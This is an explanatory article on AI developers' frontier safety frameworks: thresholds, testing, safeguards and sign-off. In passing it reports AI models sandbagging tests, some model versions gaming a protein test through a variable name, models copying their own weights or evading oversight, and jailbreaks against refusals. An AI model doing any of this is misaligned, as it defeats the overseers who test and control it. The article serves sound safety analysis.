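# Frontier safety frameworks: what AI developers promise, how growing autonomy changes the task, and whether the promises hold

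## What is a frontier safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for, the protections it will add if a model has them, and the people who decide whether the model may be trained further, used or released. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

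These documents cover a narrow range of harms. Anthropic (2023) limited the commitments in the first version of its policy to catastrophes, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The model also had to cause the harm directly, and the harm had to be one that would not have happened without it. Other parts of a company mostly handle more ordinary failings, such as biased or invented answers. OpenAI (2023) described its framework as one part of a larger safety effort that also addresses those failings.

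### The if-then idea

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. Each is a promise that if a model reaches a stated threshold, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, works through one example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

Suppose that a future model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company might promise that if it ever has such a model, it will release it only with safeguards that reliably stop even determined users from getting that advice. It would also promise to keep the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train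 the refusal away. If the company cannot provide both protections, it should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs. A developer that waited for proof of the danger would already have built the dangerous model.

People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the promise, which is part of its appeal. It requires strong safeguards once the model arrives, even if that is next year, but little more than some testing if it never does.

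An if-then commitment works only if the developer notices when the "if" has come true. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices a laboratory and the AI model, give a second group the same laboratory without the model, and test whether the first group was more likely to build a weapon. That experiment would be too dangerous to run, so testers mostly use much easier tasks, such as biology questions, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail to help someone build a weapon. A model that passes, however, may still be no use to a weapon-maker. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by introducing the safeguards when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

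Uncertainty remains even with the buffer. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

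### Which harms the frameworks cover

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Many frameworks cover chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and several also cover some form of loss of control.

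The worry with biological and chemical weapons is uplift, which means how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools already available. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon. A model that could replace an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to try.

AI could increase the risk of cyberattacks by automating them as well as by making attackers more capable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) sets one threshold for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on critical national infrastructure, and another for a model that could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations. People with modest skills can already carry out attacks of the second kind, but automation would make them cheap and allow them in large numbers.

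The ability to speed up AI research is on the list because it could quickly lead to all the other dangers, even though it harms nobody directly. Google DeepMind's example of a lower threshold was a model that triples the pace of progress in algorithms. Its example of a higher threshold was a model that could run the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which would let anyone with enough computing power quickly build models with the other dangerous abilities.

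Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop an AI system. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the early example of a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles. METR thought that such a model might be impractical to shut down if even a few people supported it.

When it announced its policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished the deliberate misuse of models, for example by terrorists or states, from destruction by models "acting autonomously in ways contrary to the intent of their designers". A developer can counter misuse by training the model to refuse, filtering what users ask for and banning people who persist. Those measures do little when no user has asked for the harm. The developer then needs evidence about misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developer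 did not intend. The developer also needs security against the model itself, because a capable enough model might copy its own weights out of the company.

The early frameworks dealt mostly with misuse. Google DeepMind's first version treated autonomy as a misuse risk, something that "bad actors" might exploit, and left misaligned AI to future versions. By version 3.0, in September 2025, the framework had separate thresholds for misalignment. The early emphasis suited the models of the time. Anthropic recalls that language models in September 2023 "were essentially chat interfaces", whereas now they browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one.

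### How the frameworks spread

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which was consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer would specify what level of AI ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A program that only plays chess was level 1. Chatbots of the time, including Claude, appeared to be level 2, because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable for it to be much use. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the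 risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy, and it required stricter security and a stricter test before release. Anthropic left level 4 and above undefined because it considered them too far off to describe. It compared the approach to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling their products.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It tracked four categories of risk (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each as low, medium, high or critical. Under the rules, a model with safeguards in place had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI has since rewritten these rules. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity,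 cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks became real.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary safety commitments by sixteen companies. The signatories included the three companies that already had frameworks, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company pledged to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company had chosen them. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at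 all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies could define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk or other factors, which partly explains why the resulting frameworks look so different.

Most of the frameworks appeared around the French summit of February 2025. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. METR lists the twelve as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of these were among the sixteen signatories at Seoul. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

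The number of developers with a published framework has since stopped growing. It was still twelve when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of every framework for *Silent Revision*. Some large developers are not among the twelve. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called on Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) had promised a framework at Seoul.

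Companies with frameworks revise them often. METR's *Published company policies*, a later edition of its index, lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.

### What the policies have in common

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies. Its comparison dates from December 2025, so the counts below do not reflect the 2026 revisions.

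- Capability thresholds: levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards (9 of the 12 policies).
- Security for model weights: measures to stop unauthorised people from getting hold of the model's files (11).
- Deployment safeguards: limits on access and on the model's behaviour that prevent misuse of its dangerous abilities (12).
- Conditions for halting deployment: a commitment not to release a model if the abilities arrive before the safeguards (9).
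- Conditions for halting development: a commitment to stop building the model in the same situation (8).
- Full elicitation: an effort by testers to draw out everything a model can do, so that a low score reflects a real limit (7).
- Timing of evaluations: a schedule for testing before release, during training and afterwards (9).
- Accountability: oversight from inside or outside the company to see that it carries out the policy (12).
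- Updates: a plan for revising the policy over time (12).

Every company promised some deployment safeguards, some oversight and some future revision, all of which can be stated loosely. Fewer promised measures that could force them to give up a product, and only seven promised to test in a way that would not underestimate the model. Eight promised to halt development, but that count is now too high because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

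METR also warns that the twelve frameworks differ from one another. Those from NVIDIA and Cohere, for example, cover harms such as unlawful discrimination as well as catastrophe.

### What the first authors hoped for

One aim of the first policies was to change how a company prepares. METR argued that writing such a policy makes a developer move from general caution to specific decisions about which abilities its current protections could not handle, which tests would reveal them, and what it must build before it can go on. Anthropic hoped that its policy would work as "an internal forcing function" by making staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it says this worked. To meet its level 3 standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block dangerous chemical and biological content. It switched on the level 3 safeguards in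 May 2025.

They also hoped that rivals would copy them. Anthropic spoke of a "race to the top", in which companies that want to build stronger models have to compete at solving safety problems. In its beta framework, OpenAI credited the organisations that had published responsible scaling policies and encouraged others in the industry to do something similar, which is decent evidence of imitation. METR had foreseen that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

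Finally, the policies were meant to be a trial run for regulation. Companies would learn by trial and error which tests and safeguards were practical, and regulators could build on that experience. METR wrote that it did not intend the policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It had revised that passage a month after publication because readers worried that the original wording suggested the opposite. METR expected outsiders to ask for higher standards than companies set for themselves.

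Legislators took up the idea, but in the United States they have so far added little of that extra strictness. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

### Frameworks, system cards and laws

A framework is easy to confuse with a system card, which some companies call a model card. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The framework contains the standing rule, for instance that a model able to help novices make biological weapons must have certain safeguards before release. The system card records how the new model scored, whether the company judged that it had reached the threshold, and which safeguards it received.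 Zhu left system cards out of the collection because they report on one point in time. A reader needs both documents to check whether a company kept its promises.

Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, unlike laws, and the first frameworks had no legal force. In California, a 2025 law known as SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. The law does not specify which standards or methods a company must adopt, but the company must follow the ones it sets out (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer may still change its framework but must publish the new version, with a justification for any material change within thirty days. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

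A company can therefore have more than one framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in response to SB 53.

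## How does a framework turn test results into a release decision?

To keep an if-then commitment, a company needs a procedure for turning test scores into a yes or a no. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one in enough detail to follow step by step. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the 2023 beta, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company applied the framework in September 2026 to GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development, but the biology tests show more clearly how the procedure ordinarily works.

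The procedure breaks down into nine steps. Only three of them produce measurements, and even those depend on judgements about what to measure.

| Step | What the company does | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describes how a model could lead to severe harm | Judgement |
| Threshold | States the ability that would make the harm much more likely | Judgement |
| Tests | Scores the model on tasks that stand in for that ability | Measurement, with tasks and pass marks chosen by judgement |
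| Elicitation | Tries to draw out everything the model can do | Measurement of what testers found, judgement about what they missed |
| Threshold decision | Decides whether the model has the ability | Judgement, informed by the scores |
| Choice of safeguards | Matches protections to each route to harm | Judgement |
| Test of safeguards | Attacks the protections to see whether they hold | Measurement for known attacks, judgement for unknown ones |
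| Residual risk | Estimates the danger that remains | Judgement |
| Sign-off | Accepts or refuses that danger | Judgement |

### From a feared harm to a threshold

OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each kind of harm it writes a threat model, an account of who or what would cause the harm and how an AI model would contribute. It then tracks an ability closely if the risk meets five criteria:

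- Plausible: there is a causal path from the model to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm would meet the definition.
- Net new: the same kind of attacker could not cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it from following.

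OpenAI judged that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met all five criteria, and it calls these tracked categories. It put five other areas into research categories, which it studies but has not yet given thresholds. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern models that act on their own or resist control: working for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), surviving and copying themselves, and undermining their own safeguards.

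The criteria leave a lot to the company's judgment. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, which are plainly severe, to the research list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, so an ability can go without a threshold because it is hard to test. OpenAI also removed persuasion, a tracked category in the beta version, from the framework altogether because it decided that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning unconvincing and pointed out that the old Critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. A model like that could surely do severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, does include risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

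For Astra, OpenAI hypothesized that lack of laboratory skill is the main obstacle for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. Much of this skill is tacit; people learn it at the bench and seldom write it down. OpenAI chose its tests based on this hypothesis. If the main obstacle were obtaining materials instead, a high score on laboratory questions would be much weaker evidence of danger.

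### High and Critical

OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each tracked category. In substance, a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without a person when connected to equipment |
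| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone |
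| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity must have adequate safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. It also needs stronger security during development, mainly to prevent theft. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that can break into computers might also break out of the systems meant to contain it. For a model that reaches High in self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls.

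At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level. As of April 2025, it had not done so, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

The fixed comparison dates matter because a company that compared each model only with the one before it could find a small uplift every time while the total grew very large. Other parts of the definitions are less precise. OpenAI does not say how much help is "meaningful" or how many well-defended systems count as "many".

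### Testing the model

OpenAI uses two types of test. Scalable evaluations are automatic and use few enough resources to run on every model the framework covers. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that, if reached, suggests the model may be at High or Critical. Deep dives are slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, that check whether the automatic tests are right.

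OpenAI gave Astra four automated tests for High biological capability. OpenAI's models refuse some dangerous questions, which lowers their scores, so the company also calculated each score with refusals counted as successes.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
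| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of the pass marks are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI used the score of the experts' most common answers. To link these measured scores to the threshold, OpenAI had to judge that a model which beats most experts at these questions might help a novice make a weapon. The samples of experts are also small. Twelve people set the standard for the unpublished protocols, so the 80th percentile depends on the two or three best of them.

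### Drawing out what the model can do

A low score means more when testers have tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. OpenAI aims to draw out as much as a determined attacker could. Testers use the model's most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. They also use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may mean training a separate "helpful-only" variant. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might.

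Refusals can determine whether a model passes a test. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's raw score fell far short of passing, but it passed once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This adjustment deliberately assumes the worst, since the model would have answered some of those questions wrongly. For the harder tests of Critical capability, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version. It scored slightly higher than ordinary Astra at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter mammalian cells (0.45 against 0.42) but slightly lower at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Because removing refusals does not always raise the score, a careful tester runs both versions and reports the higher score.

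Nobody can show that elicitation has drawn out everything a model can do. A better prompt or a new tool may reveal an ability months later, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to. This isn't evidence that Astra did so unprompted, but it makes a low score less reliable as a sign that a model is weak. Under the framework, developers respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

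Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In one protein-design test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the working candidates without being told how many there were. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred from a variable name in the test software that there was only one. Higher scores gained this way would not have shown greater skill in biology.

### Why the tests must trigger early

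To leave the buffer that Karnofsky proposed, a developer has to set the pass mark below the real threshold. The gap, or safety margin, has to cover imperfect elicitation, growth in ability between tests, and the time it takes to build safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, measured the margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better training methods. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It set a sixfold margin, so that the tests would trigger on a model with one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one.

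The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose that models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute (an invented figure). With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger at 100 units. In an unlucky case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at four times that level, 396 units. That test triggers while the model is still short of 600. With a threefold buffer, the tests should trigger at 200 units. A model could pass at 199 and not be tested again until 796, well past the danger point.

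The buffer also has to provide enough time. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, again an invented rate, a sixfold buffer would cover about nine months of growth. In the unlucky case, Anthropic would have only about two months between the alarm and the danger point.

This method's weakness is that nobody knew at what point a model would become dangerous. To set the pass mark, Anthropic had to estimate how a model with one-sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would perform, without having seen a dangerous model.

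OpenAI's framework has no fixed multiple. The company promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and it sometimes applies the stricter rules when in doubt. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). More than three weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

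A wider margin sets off the alarm earlier, so a company will more often restrict harmless models, and it will be harder to tell from the label alone how dangerous a model is.

### Deciding whether the model has crossed

OpenAI staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. It does not have to follow the tests' pass marks. OpenAI calls the decision a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

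Astra passed three of the four tests for High biological capability. OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and was considering retiring them. Without those two, the evidence was one clear pass and one clear failure. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. That seems right, because underestimating the model's biological capability could lead to serious harm.

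The evidence on Critical biological capability was thinner. Astra failed all four tests. It missed one by a modest margin, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600 at predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. OpenAI said the pass marks for the other three were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests use harmless or indirect stand-ins for weapons work, so the finding that Astra was below Critical is an expert judgement about what failing them means.

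OpenAI reached the opposite decision on cybersecurity and classified Astra as Critical. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system and exploit them without guidance. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that two were not enough.

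### Choosing and testing the safeguards

Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen and assigns safeguards to each. It is supposed to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level counts as good enough. It then has to argue that the safeguards block every known way the harm could happen.

Against a malicious user, OpenAI can argue that the model will not give dangerous help even under pressure, that monitoring will catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, it can argue that the model cannot carry out the harm on its own, that the model's values or obedience to instructions will prevent it, that people and other AI systems will catch it, or that the model lacks the permissions and connections it would need. The framework gives examples of evidence for each claim but no definitive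 list of what a release requires.

OpenAI gave Astra several layers of protection against biological misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer that looks dangerous until a further check clears it. In all conversations, a fast program flags messages on sensitive topics and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. OpenAI can also ban accounts, and it gives vetted life-science organisations more freedom than the public. It reasons that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single leaked answer matters less than a steady supply. This is plausible, but it is also a hypothesis about how attackers behave.

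Tests of these layers gave rather different results. In OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, 99.8% of Astra's responses were safe, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about high-risk biology, Astra resisted 97.3% of the time and Sol 5.8%. That comparison overstates Astra's advantage because the attack prompts were built to defeat earlier models, although half of them came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

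The beta framework used a simpler check, in which testers reran the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses test questions will score badly, but the score does not show how it would respond to someone who spends a week trying to get around the refusals. The newer method is better, though it still covers only the attacks that testers thought of.

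### Estimating the risk that remains

The results go into a Safeguards Report, which must assess the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI sets no numerical limit, and its public summary of the report on Astra contains no overall estimate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance, the document is not much of a commitment. The objection is fair, but a simple calculation shows that setting a number would also cause problems.

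Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack that would kill 5,000 people if it succeeded. Without the model, each has a one in 1,000 chance of success. Full help from the model multiplies that chance by five. The safeguards stop 90% of the attempts to use the model, and the people they stop fall back on other tools.

Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. With the model and no safeguards, it is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The model has added 0.08 attacks a year. Safeguards remove nine-tenths of that addition and leave 0.008, which is one extra attack every 125 years. At 5,000 deaths each, this comes to an average of 40 deaths a year. As a formula:

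Added attacks per year = attempts × chance of success without the model × (uplift − 1) × (1 − share stopped)

The next table changes the inputs, mostly by a factor of ten.

| Change to the example | Added attacks per year | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 200 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| 1% chance of success without the model instead of 0.1% | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
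| Uplift of 50 times instead of 5 | 0.098 | 10 years |
| Safeguards stop 99% instead of 90% | 0.0008 | 1,250 years |
| Safeguards stop nothing | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| 200 attempts and a 1% chance | 0.8 | 15 months |

A tenfold error in one input changes the answer about tenfold, and two such errors in the same direction turn a remote danger into one expected almost every year. Errors of this size are easy to make because nobody has a reliable count of serious attempts, and successes are so rare that their frequency is weak evidence of the odds. The share of attempts that safeguards stop is also uncertain. The results of OpenAI's and SecureBio's tests, if treated as leak rates, would be 0.2% and 17.1%, more than eighty times apart. The two tests used different requests and counted different things, and neither measures what would happen in real attempts.

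Using the middle estimate can understate the expected harm. Suppose an analyst thinks that 2, 20 and 200 attempts a year are equally likely. The average is 74, which gives about 0.03 added attacks a year, nearly four times the result from using 20. When an input might be off by a factor of ten either way, the high end accounts for most of the expected harm.

The formula also treats all attackers alike, but safeguards probably stop unskilled attackers more often than skilled ones. If the two people who get through each had a 1% chance of success without the model, the model would add 2 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.08 attacks a year. That equals the figure in the original example without safeguards, even though the safeguards still stop 90% of attempts.

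For these reasons, a single figure for residual risk would look more exact than it is. The calculation is still useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it and can see which ones matter. If a committee wrote down its range for each input, others could at least dispute those ranges. Even with perfect inputs, somebody would have to decide whether the model's benefits justified one extra attack every 125 years.

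### Who signs off

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

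The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. This leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The leadership can act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster", or delay, a decision. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. For Astra, the group made its recommendation after considering the internal Safeguards Report, and the leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

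This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, but it gives the decision to the people with the strongest commercial reasons to release. Inside the company, only the board can overrule them, and the framework gives no outsider a veto. Outside experts may test a model or its safeguards when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Outsiders can therefore inspect much of the evidence, but usually only after the decision is made.

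OpenAI has begun to extend the procedure to earlier stages. In August 2026, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise that framework. A month later, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It was working on a framework to codify this practice. The practice would require judging the evidence before training is finished, when there is less of it.

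## How do the companies' frameworks differ, and how complete are they?

Other developers differ from OpenAI at almost every step of the procedure. The table below compares five frameworks. The entry for Google DeepMind comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the entry for Meta from its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), and the entry for xAI, the maker of Grok, from the framework it put into effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). The entry for Anthropic follows the Future of Life Institute's summary of version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since revised.

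| Company | Risks covered | Form of the threshold | What crossing it requires | Can it stop training? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Abilities, at two levels (High and Critical) | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a designee, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse the decision |
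| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by models, automated research | Abilities, described mostly in words | An argument that the risk is acceptable | Only as an option to consider, depending on competitors | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Abilities, at two levels (Tracked and Critical) | Adequate security, and approval of the residual risk before release | No explicit stop, though poor security could count against further training | An unnamed "governance function" |
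| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Contribution to a catastrophic outcome, at two levels (High and Critical) | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | Yes, at Critical, if the risk is not acceptable | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Risk tiers that xAI mentions but does not define | Measures that make the risk acceptable | Yes in principle, if xAI finds the risk unacceptable | Nobody named |

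The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the separate documents that both companies wrote to meet their legal duties. In those documents, OpenAI adds manipulation and loss of control, and Anthropic adds cyberattacks and manipulation.

The companies also set different thresholds for how much harm their frameworks cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's August 2025 version started at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and Anthropic's compliance framework starts at more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars. OpenAI's main framework starts at thousands of deaths, so an attack that killed 200 people would fall below its threshold but above the other two. Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm and gives no figure for either.

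### Google DeepMind's two tiers

Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, has five of these levels. It introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to detect the potential for significant harm at a lower level of ability.

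| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction (Tracked) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None stated |
| Weapons of mass destruction (Critical) | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks (Critical) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
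| Harmful manipulation (Critical, exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (Tracked) | Understand its own situation and get round basic oversight, so that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | None stated |
| AI research, acceleration (Critical) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
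| AI research, automation (Critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels describe how well a company protects a model's weights. Google DeepMind takes them from RAND, a US research organisation, except for level 2+, which is its own. Level 2+ builds on RAND's level 2 with defences such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. Level 3 adds measures to stop any one person acting alone from accessing the weights, and level 4 isolates the weights further and hardens the data centres.

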